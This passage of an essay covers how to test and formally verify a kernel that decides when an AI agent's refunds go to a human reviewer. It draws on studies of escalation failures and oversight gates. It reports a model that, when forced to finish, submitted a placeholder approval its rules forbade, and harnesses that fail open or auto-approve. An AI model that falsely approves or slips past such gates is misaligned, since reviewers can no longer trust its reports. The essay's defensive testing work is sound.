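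The misplaced check causes harm only when two things are true at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) attributes most faults to interactions among a small number of components, which is why testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination. The refund kernel has two kinds of action (permitted and forbidden), three of score (missing, low and high), three of amount (below, at and above the limit) and two of recipient. That makes 36 combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with the same numbers of values, in which nine tests cover every pair. No smaller set could do so, because score and amount alone form nine pairs. One such set for the refund kernel is:

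| Score | Amount | Action | Recipient | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | delete account | unknown | deny |
| none | 500 | refund | known | escalate |
| none | 600 | refund | known | escalate |
| 0.1 | 40 | refund | known | allow |
| 0.1 | 500 | refund | unknown | escalate |
| 0.1 | 600 | delete account | known | deny |
| 0.9 | 40 | refund | known | escalate |
| 0.9 | 500 | delete account | known | deny |
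| 0.9 | 600 | refund | unknown | escalate |

All three tests with a forbidden action would expose the misplaced check. But all nine tests would pass if the programmer made the much simpler mistake of forgetting the amount limit, because both refunds of 600 have another reason to go to a human. The earlier eight tests catch the forgotten limit but not the misplaced check, so the kernel needs both kinds of test.

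A computer could run all 36 combinations in a fraction of a second, but someone would have to work out the right answer to each from the policy. That becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for any two conditions. Free tools such as ACTS and PICT generate such sets of tests. Finding the smallest set is harder when some pairs of values cannot occur together, but a few extra tests are usually acceptable for a kernel.

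### Cases that must not escalate

A kernel that escalated everything would pass every test whose expected result is "escalate". It would also save the reviewer no work and, as AWS warns, lead them to approve without reading. Two of the eight tests would catch such a kernel because their expected result is "allow".

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) builds the same safeguard into a set of 100 test cases for AI agents that check bank customers. In one scenario, a company has a hidden owner whom the agent must look up and report. In the paired scenario, the customer shares a name with a politically exposed person, such as a government official, but has a different date of birth and nationality. The bank's policy treats that as a false match, so the agent must not escalate. Some cases differ by a single number. For example, lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses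 the right action. An agent that always escalates fails one case in each such pair.

False alarms are especially likely when a trigger searches for words. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote text patterns to spot urgent symptoms in simulated medical messages. One pattern, meant to find a numb arm, matched "pharmacy, lot number" because those words contain "arm" and "numb". Others escalated a patient whose rash had "no blisters" and patients whose records mentioned suicidal thoughts only to rule them out. A tester could have caught these errors with ordinary messages that use the alarming words harmlessly.

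### What happens after the trigger fires

`decide` only returns the word "escalate". The harness then has to hold the refund, tell a human and wait for an answer, and any of these steps can fail even when the decision is correct. A test can replace the payment system with a stand-in that records every call, propose a refund of 600, and check that the stand-in receives no payment and that the reviewer receives the amount, the recipient and the reason.

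Next, the tester lets the deadline pass without a reply and checks that the refund stays unpaid. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) recommends treating a timeout as a denial. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes a system that pauses the agent until somebody approves the action, but that also has a setting for automatic approval. A test of the pause must therefore use the live system's settings, or it may check a safeguard that is switched off in the live system.

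An error in the kernel itself needs the same test. The harness in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets an action go ahead if the check crashes, because its designers did not want faulty checks to block legitimate work. If a refund kernel crashed because it compared a missing score with 0.8, that harness would let the shop pay the refund, whereas a fail-closed harness would hold it.

Running out of time can also produce an approval in a less obvious way. In *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), language models reviewed fictional company projects against written rules. When the harness forced DeepSeek v4.1 Flash to finish one review, the model submitted a placeholder approval for a project that the rules required it to reject. Canale recommends specifying what happens after a timeout or a malformed answer, and preventing repeated calls from carrying out the same commitment twice. In the refund kernel,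 if a reviewer clicks "approve" twice, only one payment should go out.

The approval must also match the refund that the shop pays. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a correctness rule that compares only the type of operation and its target. Under this rule, a human could approve adding one line to a file and the agent could add a different one. In the shop, the same mistake would be approving a refund of 600 and paying that customer 6,000. A tester can change the amount after the approval and check that the harness requires a new approval.

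Even tests designed to reach a human may not get that far. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes 12 test cases for a system that calls a human only after several automatic layers fail to settle the matter. The cases included forced changes to shared code, database migrations and sensitive messages. Only four went through the whole process, from the request for approval to the right final outcome. Earlier layers caught the other eight. Fokou considers this correct, since the human is meant to be the last resort. However, seven of the 12 actions were legitimate, so at least three of the eight that never reached a human were too.

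Only four of the twelve tests provide evidence about the path to the human. A test that checks only whether a harmful action failed can't distinguish an early denial from a human's refusal, so it should also record which layer made the decision. Fokou's test program also supplied the human's replies, so the four cases do not show whether a real person would have seen the request and answered in time.

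A live drill can check that last step. Every morning, the shop could send a marked test refund of 600 through the real system with the payment disabled. If the refund does not reach the reviewer's queue, an alarm would go out through a separate channel. FirstEnergy had no routine check of this kind.

### Triggers in code and triggers in prompts

A software engineer's tutorial for freeCodeCamp shows how thoroughly a team can test triggers written as code. The author built a customer-support agent during a 24-hour contest. A language model first labels each ticket with its topic and any risks, such as a stolen card. An ordinary Python function then decides whether the agent answers, politely declines or hands the ticket to a human. The function is a chain of eight "if"s, so nine tests could cover every branch. The author wrote fifteen, with at least one for each branch.

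Those tests could not show whether the limits were sensible. The author had set them using only ten labelled tickets and later concluded that more data might have moved one limit from 0.30 to 0.42. The search for attempts to manipulate the agent worked only in English, although one ticket contained an attempt in French. The agent also handed over whole tickets when only one of several questions was risky.

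The published function also shows why the list of conditions should come from the policy. The author intended tickets without a topic label to go to a human, but the function has no branch for this. Unless an earlier step fills in the label, such a ticket gets an automatic answer if it has no risk flags and closely matches a help page. Tests of every branch cannot reveal the problem, but a test written from the author's stated rule would.

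Many teams instead write their triggers in the model's prompt, for example "if the customer asks about billing, hand over to a human". tianpan.co's *Agent Branch Coverage* describes a team whose support agent had passed all 240 of its test cases for six months. The team then changed one sentence in the prompt to adjust the tone, and the next day the agent handed three times as many conversations to humans. The tests still passed because none was a borderline case.

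The blog proposes having the model name the rule it is applying with each action. When a team first counted these names, it found that three rules had never fired in 240 test cases and that one had fired in 192. The count helps find untested rules, but it is weaker evidence than a coverage report because a model can name one rule and follow another, whereas a coverage tool records which code ran.

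Leaving the decision to the model's judgment means that the limit itself is unknown. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where it should be. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c*ʷ the cost of a wrong action and *c*ˡ the cost of a human review. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*ʷ on average, so the agent should escalate when this exceeds *c*ˡ, that is, when

*p* < 1 − *c*ˡ/*c*ʷ

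If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. To find the thresholds models actually use, the researchers gave them predictions of known accuracy and found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change when humans are called, even with the same prompt.

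GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87% after the researchers stated the fourfold cost and let it reason for longer. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its share to nearly 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated how accurate the prediction was. An agent handling real refunds rarely has that accuracy figure, but a kernel can apply `amount > 500` without one.

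Models can also miss triggers that the prompt describes explicitly. Zheng and colleagues told five small open models to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and warned them that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward cases, so a test set without complications would have made it look reliable. One of the researchers decided the right answers, and no clinicians reviewed them.

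Adding triggers written in code reduced the misses to between 12% and 24%. These triggers searched the text for listed phrases. They recognised all 30 phrases the researchers tried but none of the 30 paraphrases. The researchers had chosen paraphrases that avoided the listed words, so the result is not an estimate of how often the triggers would miss real messages. It does show that a coded trigger is reliable only for the input it checks. Code can check a number, such as the refund amount, much more easily than the meaning of a sentence.

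A prompt-based trigger also needs repeated trials of the same case. Canale's rules, written as ordinary code, passed all 1,700 reviews, while three language models passed 95%, 83% and 74%. Canale then had each model review 15 of the projects three times, counting a run as successful only if every review in it passed:

| Model | Successful runs out of 45 | Projects that passed all three times, out of 15 |
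|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 11 | 0 |

Most failures in the main experiment occurred because the models quoted evidence inexactly or incompletely, and the models usually reached the right decision. Even so, a single successful run is a poor predictor of the next one. The team therefore has to estimate a failure rate for each trigger in a prompt, and re-estimate it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

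### Triggers that never receive their input

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Their paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, was written for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents, asking whether the criteria would have triggered, at which step and on what evidence. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

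The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but gradual harm was harder to handle. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the required 4. The incident led to escalation only because another criterion groups events with a common cause. The researchers point out that California's AI law, SB 53, has no such provision.

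Gomez and colleagues conclude that triggers depend on definitions, which depend on data. If either is missing, the trigger cannot work, however carefully its logic is written. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious harm to a person's health", but sets no measurable threshold for "serious". A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn whether harm followed, so a rule that requires confirmed harm may never fire. A shop has the same problem if its policy requires the kernel to escalate "suspicious" refunds without defining the word, or if it sets a daily limit but the kernel has no record of earlier refunds.

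Some harms happen so often that a simple trigger would always be on. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers propose escalating when the rate of such a harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires agreed categories and enough data to set a baseline.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the results depend on the assessors' judgment. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both led to escalation only after the researchers assessed the combined harm, and another team might have judged it differently. The finding that escalation depends on definitions and data is better supported than the individual verdicts, because a rule cannot be triggered by a fact missing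 from its input.

Li and Wang measured how often an agent loses such facts. In some of their tests, several components shared the work and passed each other written summaries. With Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, a three-stage pipeline lost 9 of the 16 relevant facts that had to pass through two handovers, and a coordinator with helpers lost 22 of 26. A single agent with no handovers lost none. GPT-4.1-mini lost only 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with the coordinator. When a summary left out a warning sign, the agent failed to escalate, and when it left out the evidence that cleared a customer, the agent escalated needlessly.

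A test that calls `decide` with the right inputs cannot reveal this kind of loss, so the shop also needs a test for each trigger that starts where the information enters the system and ends in the reviewer's queue. For example, one test could start with a customer's message asking for the refund to go to a stranger's account.

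## The case against coverage as a measure of good tests

Critics of coverage agree that a branch nobody has run is a risk, but they object to using the percentage to judge how good the tests are. Tests can run every branch of the refund kernel and still miss a bug that lets a dangerous refund through, and the coverage report is the same whether or not they catch it.

### Tests that run the code without checking it

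A test that ignores the kernel's answer still counts towards coverage, and a tester can write one by accident. Suppose a tester writes this line, where Ana is a customer on file:

```python
assert decide("refund", 0.9, 40, "Ana")
```

Python's `assert` makes a test fail if the expression after it is false. But Python treats any non-empty text as true, so this test passes whether the kernel returns "escalate", "deny" or "allow". The tester should have added `== "escalate"`. If all eight refund tests had this mistake, they would still reach 100% branch coverage but could detect only faults that crash the program.

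Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured how much a test's checks matter. They put small faults into eleven open-source Java libraries and ran the developers' own tests. Then they switched off the assertions, so the tests ran the same code but ignored the results. Branch coverage did not change, but in Commons CLI, a library for reading command-line options, the share of faults detected fell from 90.6% to 48.6%. It fell in the other ten libraries too, though never to zero, mainly because some faults cause a crash, and a crash fails a test even without an assertion.

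A second experiment left the tests unchanged, which is closer to ordinary practice because few developers delete all their assertions. The researchers forced each covered branch to go the other way and reran the tests that reached it. No test failed for 18.2% of the covered outcomes, and a third of the methods with full coverage contained at least one such outcome. One of these methods builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests covered all eight of its outcomes but checked only that the text existed and began with the right words, so the researchers could reverse seven of them without any test failing.

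Some of these outcomes don't point to a careless test. In eight of the 22 examined closely, reversing the branch changed no result that mattered. In eleven, the test would have needed a different input to show a difference. In two, the test failed to check a visible difference, and the last was a measurement artifact. The sample is small, but it suggests that badly chosen inputs are a bigger problem than missing assertions in mature libraries.

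An older method looks for unchecked code by tracing which statements affect the values that tests check. According to *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022), Schuler and Zeller, who invented the method, found that on average, 24% of the statements that tests ran had no influence on any check. The method still overstates how much the tests check, because a statement can affect a value even if a fault in that statement wouldn't change the value. When Rahman and colleagues reversed branch outcomes that the method had counted as checked, the tests missed 19% of the changes.

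Weak checking is easier to avoid in a safety kernel than in most code, because the kernel's whole output is one word. The original five refund tests compare that word with the right answer, so reversing any of the kernel's eight outcomes would make at least one of them fail. For *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) emptied methods one at a time in 14 Java projects and looked for tests that still passed. They judged the share of unnoticed deletions acceptable for tests of small units, but not for tests that run a large part of a system at once. A coverage figure therefore deserves more trust when it comes from tests that call `decide` directly than from tests of the whole agent.

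### Rules that nobody wrote

Coverage is the percentage of existing code that the tests run, so a missing rule cannot lower it. *TotT: Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) gives the example of a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code that calls it handles the fatal error but wrongly treats a recoverable error as success. Tests for success and the fatal error give 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the bug without adding coverage, so anyone who removed tests that add no coverage would delete it.

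The last line of the refund kernel has the same weakness. If the programmer forgets a rule, such as the daily limit, the coverage report won't show that it is missing.

Deleting a rule can even raise branch coverage. If the tester had never tried a missing score, the other seven tests would reach seven of the eight outcomes, or 87.5%. If the programmer then deleted the check for a missing score, six outcomes would remain and the tests would reach all of them. Coverage would rise to 100%, even though a missing score would now crash the kernel.

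Tests written from the policy can catch a forgotten rule, but they do so whether or not anyone measures coverage.

### One input out of many

Branch coverage requires one input for each outcome, but most outcomes have many possible inputs. The kernel can allow 50,000 different refund amounts, from 0.01 to 500 in whole cents, and the eight tests use two of them. Two are enough only if the code treats the other amounts the same way.

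Niedermayr and colleagues show how an unlucky choice of input can hide a fault. In their example, a calculator starts at zero, and a test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test runs every branch, but it would also pass if the addition did nothing, because zero is even.

Rahman and colleagues give an example closer to the kernel's comparisons, in which a method should return true if two intervals touch without overlapping. The original test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. Suppose the programmer mistakenly lets the first interval end at or before the start of the second, instead of exactly at it. The method still gives the right answer for both pairs. A test with 0–10 and 15–20, which lie apart, would expose the mistake, because the faulty method reports that they touch. This test reaches no new branch outcome, so a coverage report would not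 show that it is missing.

The refund kernel contains a fault of this kind, and all eight tests miss it. Computers usually store fractions in a format that includes a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, returns NaN as the average of an empty list. If the shop's risk program averages the ratings of a customer's past orders, it could give a customer with no past orders a score of NaN.

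Suppose such a customer, already on file, is due a refund of 40. The kernel goes through its lines in order:

1. Refunds are on the permitted list, so the kernel does not deny the request.
2. NaN is not the same as Python's `None`, so the score does not count as missing.
3. The amount is below the limit and the recipient is known.
4. Asking whether NaN is at least 0.8 gives "false", as does any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN, so the kernel does not escalate.
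5. The kernel returns "allow".

The policy does not mention NaN, but it sends refunds with missing scores to a human, and a score that the risk program could not calculate is no more reassuring than a missing one. The kernel treats NaN as a low score, so the refund takes the same path as the harmless refund in the tests. A test for it would not increase branch coverage or even MC/DC.

The repair is to make the kernel allow a refund only if the score is definitely low:

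```python
    if not (score < 0.8):                         return "escalate"
```

For ordinary numbers, this gives the same answers as before. For NaN, the comparison is false, `not` turns that into true, and the kernel escalates. The eight tests pass with 100% coverage on either version of the line. The amount needs a similar repair, because `NaN > 500` is also false. The amount can be NaN because it comes from the model's tool call, and Python's standard JSON parser accepts NaN as a number.

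Testers often overlook unusual values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,320 tests that four language models had written for complicated Java functions. Among the tests that ran successfully, those for functions that could receive a missing value included one only 34.8% of the time. The figure was 23.8% for negative numbers, 38.8% for empty inputs and above 93% for plain true-or-false inputs. The tests also scored only 0.10 out of 1 for checking the code that handles errors. A safety kernel exists largely to handle unusual inputs, so a team that asks a model to write its tests should name the unusual values to include.

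### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing directly measures whether tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

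The table shows five mutants of the original refund kernel. The six-test suite contains the original five tests and the one with an unknown recipient. The eight-test suite adds one test with a refund of exactly 500 and one with a score of exactly 0.8.

| Change to the kernel | Six tests | Eight tests | Which tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 500" becomes "500 or more" | survives | killed | Exactly 500 |
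| "or" becomes "and" in the third line | killed | killed | Large refund, Unknown recipient |
| "At least 0.8" becomes "over 0.8" | survives | killed | Exactly 0.8 |
| The missing-score check disappears | killed | killed | Missing score |
| The result for a high score becomes "allow" | killed | killed | High score, Exactly 0.8 |
| **Mutation score** | **60%** | **100%** | |

The six tests have full branch coverage and full MC/DC, but they detect only three of the five faults. The tester can also use the two surviving faults to see what to add, which here is an input exactly at each limit. In the Java libraries that Rahman and colleagues studied, 53% of the surviving mutants could be exposed only by a new input, because they had never changed the path of any test.

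The tests with the careless `assert decide(...)` would kill one of the five mutants, the one that crashes because it lacks the missing-score check. They would have 100% coverage but a mutation score of 20%.

Real agents have the same kind of gap. Xiong and colleagues studied ten agents and found an average mutation score of 34% in the harness code that depends on the model's output. Low coverage explains much of this low score, since a mutant in code that no test runs always survives. Kimi Code is more informative, because its tests reached 83% of the branches in that code and still missed 29% of the mutants.

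Mutation testing can be slow because the tool has to rerun the relevant tests for every mutant, though this takes only seconds for a five-line kernel. Equivalent mutants, which are changes that don't affect what the program does, are a harder problem. For example, replacing `score is None` with `score == None` gives the same result whether the score is a number or missing. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, and no general method can identify them all, so a person has to examine the surviving mutants.

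The score also depends on which faults the tool inserts. The original five refund tests kill the same three mutants as the six, although they would miss a forgotten recipient check. If the tool added a sixth mutant with that check deleted, only the set of six tests would kill it. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) explain in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that using small artificial faults assumes that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complicated ones. They find the evidence for both assumptions interesting but not fully convincing, and they warn against using one unproven substitute for real faults to validate another.

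The eight tests now reach 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC and kill all five mutants, but the kernel still allows a refund when the score is NaN. Replacing `score >= 0.8` with `not (score < 0.8)` would fix this fault. If a mutation tool did make that change, all eight tests would still pass, and the tester would probably dismiss the mutant as equivalent because the two expressions agree for every ordinary number.

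### A release gate that did not run its checks

Many teams use a release gate, a program that runs a list of checks and blocks a new version if any of them fails. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that reported passes for about two weeks although it was not running all its checks.

The gate guarded a system that searches stored sensor readings for particular conditions. One of the system's databases had not been set up where the gate ran, so every check that read it stopped with an error and was recorded as unavailable. The gate completed neither of its two checks for false alarms and six of its eight checks for inconsistent results. It reported a pass after 48 seconds. The short run time looked healthy but was partly due to the unfinished checks.

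The cause was the rule for deciding the verdict. The false-alarm part collected the checks that had produced a result, counted the failures among them, and passed if there were none. In Python, such a rule could look like this:

```python
finished = [r for r in results if r is not None]
failures = [r for r in finished if r == "fail"]
verdict = "fail" if failures else "pass"
```

If no check finishes, the list of failures is empty and the verdict is "pass". The consistency part had the same weakness. It combined the results it had into a single value and failed only if that value was `False`. With no results, the value would have been a marker for "no answer", not `False`, so that part would also have passed.

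Two tests would give this Python version full branch coverage, one in which every check passes and one in which a check fails. Neither would reveal the problem, which appears only when checks don't finish. The refund kernel makes the same mistake with NaN. It escalates only if a comparison shows that the score is high, so it treats a score it cannot compare as low.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release as a failure does. The gate now works out from the definitions how many checks should run and compares that with how many did. On the next run it blocked the release over the same six of eight that it had been passing. It passed again only after the team fixed the underlying gaps and every expected check ran. Of the eleven new tests for the repaired rule, six fail on the old one. Jeon recommends using an input in which nothing runs to test any rule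 that counts failures.

The repaired gate still does not test whether the checks are good. Separate work found a detector in the same system that was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped triggering, the gate would still have reported a pass. Jeon does not identify the system, so outsiders cannot inspect it, and a single case does not show how often this happens. But the mechanism is easy to reproduce, and Jeon later found it in a checking script of his own, which he had read several times without noticing it.

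The shop could make this mistake with its refund tests if somebody switched off a test and the release script only counted failures. Coverage would help a little, because it would fall to 87.5% if either the forbidden-action test or the missing-score test didn't run. But the shop could lose any one of the other six tests and still have 100% coverage, because another test reaches the same outcomes. The script should therefore require that all eight tests ran and passed.

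### When the percentage becomes a target

Some of the best-known criticism is about how people behave once a manager demands a number. Fowler (2012) argues in *Test Coverage* that a team given a coverage target will reach it, and can easily do so with poor tests. He expects thoughtful testing to produce coverage in the upper 80s or 90s, and he would suspect a team with 100% of writing tests just to raise the figure. ploeh blog's *Code coverage is a useless target measure* (2015) goes further and tells managers to set no coverage goals, arguing that a goal will make the code worse.

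This could easily happen with the refund kernel. A developer under pressure opens the coverage report, finds an outcome that no test has reached, and tries inputs until one reaches it. The quickest way to finish the test is to copy the kernel's output into it as the expected result. If that line returns "allow" by mistake, the test now requires "allow" and will fail when somebody corrects the kernel. Mutation testing would not expose the error either, because it treats the current program as correct and only checks whether the tests fail when the program is changed.

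Language models can produce such tests in large numbers. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), a model that tests its own code tends to try the ordinary case and check the result weakly. Otterson had a model write tests for four Python programs, then gave it the list of surviving mutants and asked for tests to kill them. The new tests killed an average of 78% of those mutants. It therefore seems more useful to give a model a list of undetected faults than a coverage percentage to reach, as long as the expected answers come from the policy.

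There is less evidence that targets make human developers' tests worse. *Testability First!* (Ghafari, Eggiman and Nierstrasz, 2019) studied a large Swiss logistics company that introduced a goal of 40% to 80% coverage for new parts of one of its systems. Tests written after that had a significantly higher mutation score than the older ones. The company also improved its planning and its communication with the customer around the same time, so the goal may not have caused the improvement. Still, the target did not lead to large numbers of empty tests, perhaps because it was well below 100%.

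Defenders of coverage accept most of this criticism but say the percentage should be used to find gaps, not to grade tests. Fowler considers coverage useful for finding untested code and a figure below 50% a sign of trouble. *100% coverage is not that trivial* (ploeh blog, 2025) questions the common argument that the number means little because 100% is easy to reach. Its author admits he has used that argument himself.

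The defenders' reply is stronger for a safety kernel than for a whole application. In a large program, the last few per cent of branches are often awkward to reach, which tempts people to write contrived tests. In the refund kernel, every outcome is easy to reach and the policy determines the right answer, so a gap in coverage is worth investigating, as it is in aviation.

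## The case for proving the kernel correct

The eight refund tests miss the NaN fault because nobody thought of trying NaN. Advocates of formal verification don't want safety to depend on what testers think of, so they write down something the kernel must never do and prove that no input can make the kernel do it. This is usually too much work for a whole application, but a kernel small enough for full branch coverage has few paths, and a proof has to cover each of them only once. Ammann did this by hand for the seven operations of his traffic-light kernel. Software can now check such proofs and often find them.

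Python stores a score like 0.1 in 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion bit patterns. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 585,000 years, and the score is only one of the kernel's four inputs. A proof treats the score as an unknown and covers every value at once.

### What the tools do

A theorem prover, such as Lean or Rocq, checks proofs that a person or a language model has written in a formal language. A small part of the prover does the checking, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

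An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, can prove a rule without the user writing the proof. It takes a formula with unknowns and searches for values that make the formula true, using built-in methods for integers, floating-point numbers and other kinds of data. To prove a rule, an engineer asks the solver for an input that breaks it. If the solver finds one, the engineer can use it as a failing test. If the solver establishes that none exists, the rule holds for every input. On a hard formula, the solver may run out of time without an answer.

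A bounded model checker, such as Kani for the programming language Rust, starts from the program's own code. It treats the inputs as unknowns, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and passes the resulting formula to a solver. The check covers every input within that bound. The bound would matter if the refund kernel enforced a daily limit by looping over the customer's earlier refunds, since a check of up to 20 refunds would not cover a customer with 21. A theorem prover can cover any number of refunds by induction, showing that if the rule holds so far, one more refund cannot break it.

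### The refund rules as theorems

The shop's main rule is that no refund over 500 goes out without a human. As a theorem about the kernel, it reads:

∀ action, score, amount, recipient: amount > 500 ⇒ decide(action, score, amount, recipient) ≠ "allow"

The proof goes through the code line by line for any amount over 500. If the action is not on the permitted list, the first line returns "deny". If the action is permitted but the score is missing, the second line returns "escalate". In all other cases the kernel reaches the third line, where the amount alone makes the decision true, and returns "escalate". The proof does not depend on the score's value, so it holds for all scores, including NaN.

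A second rule covers risk:

∀ action, score, amount, recipient: decide(action, score, amount, recipient) = "allow" ⇒ score < 0.8

This proof can't be completed because the kernel returns "allow" only if `score >= 0.8` is false, which doesn't guarantee that the score is below 0.8. A Python float can be NaN, which makes both `score >= 0.8` and `score < 0.8` false. An SMT solver could find a counterexample, such as a refund of 40 to a known recipient with a score of NaN. Changing the condition to `not (score < 0.8)` makes the proof work, because the kernel then returns "allow" only when `score < 0.8` is true.

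The solver finds the fault only if the engineer models the score as a floating-point number, which can be NaN. If the engineer models it as a real number, the proof succeeds even though the kernel is faulty.

A solver can also check whether a mutant is equivalent, which mutation testing leaves to human judgment. A solver whose number format includes NaN would return it as an input on which the original line and the repaired one differ.

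### How Amazon built Cedar

Cedar, the rule language that AWS uses for agents, is an example of this in a real product. Its engine takes a request and a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules, and returns "allow" or "deny". Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that the team wrote the core of the engine twice. Customers use a fast version in Rust. The other version is a readable model in Lean, about a tenth as long, which leaves out optimisations, detailed error messages and the rule parser.

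The team proved seven properties of the model. Four concern the decision itself:

- If any forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, at least one permit rule applied.
- Changing the order of the rules, or repeating one, never changes the decision.

The refund kernel lacks the last property, which is why moving its permitted-list check to the end causes harm. The fifth theorem is that a shortcut for skipping rules irrelevant to a request never changes the answer. The sixth is about the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. A rule it accepts cannot later fail with a type error, such as comparing two users with "less than". The seventh is that Cedar's functions always finish.

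The authorizer and evaluator, which together produce the decision, took little work to prove correct. Their model has 897 lines, and its proofs have 347. The validator's model has only 532 lines but needed 4,686 lines of proof. A safety kernel has more in common with the authorizer and evaluator than with the validator.

All four bugs the team found while writing the proofs were in the validator. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it finishes, and while working on that proof the team found the first bug, which would have made the validator run forever on some inputs. They found the other three while working on the proof about type errors.

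None of this proves anything about the Rust code. To connect the two versions, the team used differential random testing, in which a program generates random rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. The team also used property-based testing, which checks a general property on many generated inputs without needing a second version. Each kind of test ran for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. Together they found 21 bugs:

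| What the tests checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean authorizers give the same answer | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators give the same answer | 4 |
| Printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A rule that the validator accepts causes no type error | 3 |
| Random bytes do not crash the parser | 0 |

Sometimes the bug was in the model. For example, it rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently. There were several reasonable ways to measure it, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users. The six authorizer bugs came from details such as how to read an address, just as the refund kernel's worst fault comes from how Python compares numbers. The tests that combined several simple rules found none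 of the six bugs.

### What Cedar implies for unit tests

The Cedar team did not copy its unit tests to the Lean model, because it could prove the properties it cared about there. But it kept the tests of the Rust code, which is the version customers run. Those tests total 20,458 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production code.

Experience with Cedar also supports the critics of coverage. One generator of random rules reached every line, yet many of its inputs only exercised error handling. In a typical run of another generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", so they tested almost nothing. Disselkoen and colleagues added a generator that reduced the share of such trivial expressions to 9.7%, although a coverage report would not have shown the need for it.

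The team lists nine bugs that its random tests missed. One was the validator's endless loop, which the proof exposed. Another was in the Rust code for `in`, which checks whether a user belongs to a group. A rule such as "forbid interns to issue refunds" depends on that check. The theorems about the model were still true, but the running code could get membership wrong, and the random tests never produced an input that triggered the bug. The developers fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source.

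Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when evaluated, which matters if it is used as a safety kernel. Suppose the shop permits refunds in general but forbids those with a score of 0.8 or more. If a request arrives without a score, the forbid rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the refund under the permit rule. The theorem about forbid rules still holds, because it covers only rules that apply. The validator can prevent such errors, but only if the shop runs it on its rules and the requests contain the data in the agreed format.

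### Checking the rules as well as the engine

AWS has since donated Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, calls it perfectly timed for AI agents. One reason is that Cedar can translate a customer's own rules into a formula for an SMT solver. A shop that tidies up its rules can use the solver to look for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If the solver proves that none exists, the two versions make the same decision on every request, which no collection of regression tests could establish.

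In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to agents' rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and past tool calls, and automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict or would let the agent reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. The rules take effect outside the harness, and Greenlight denies access to tools by default.

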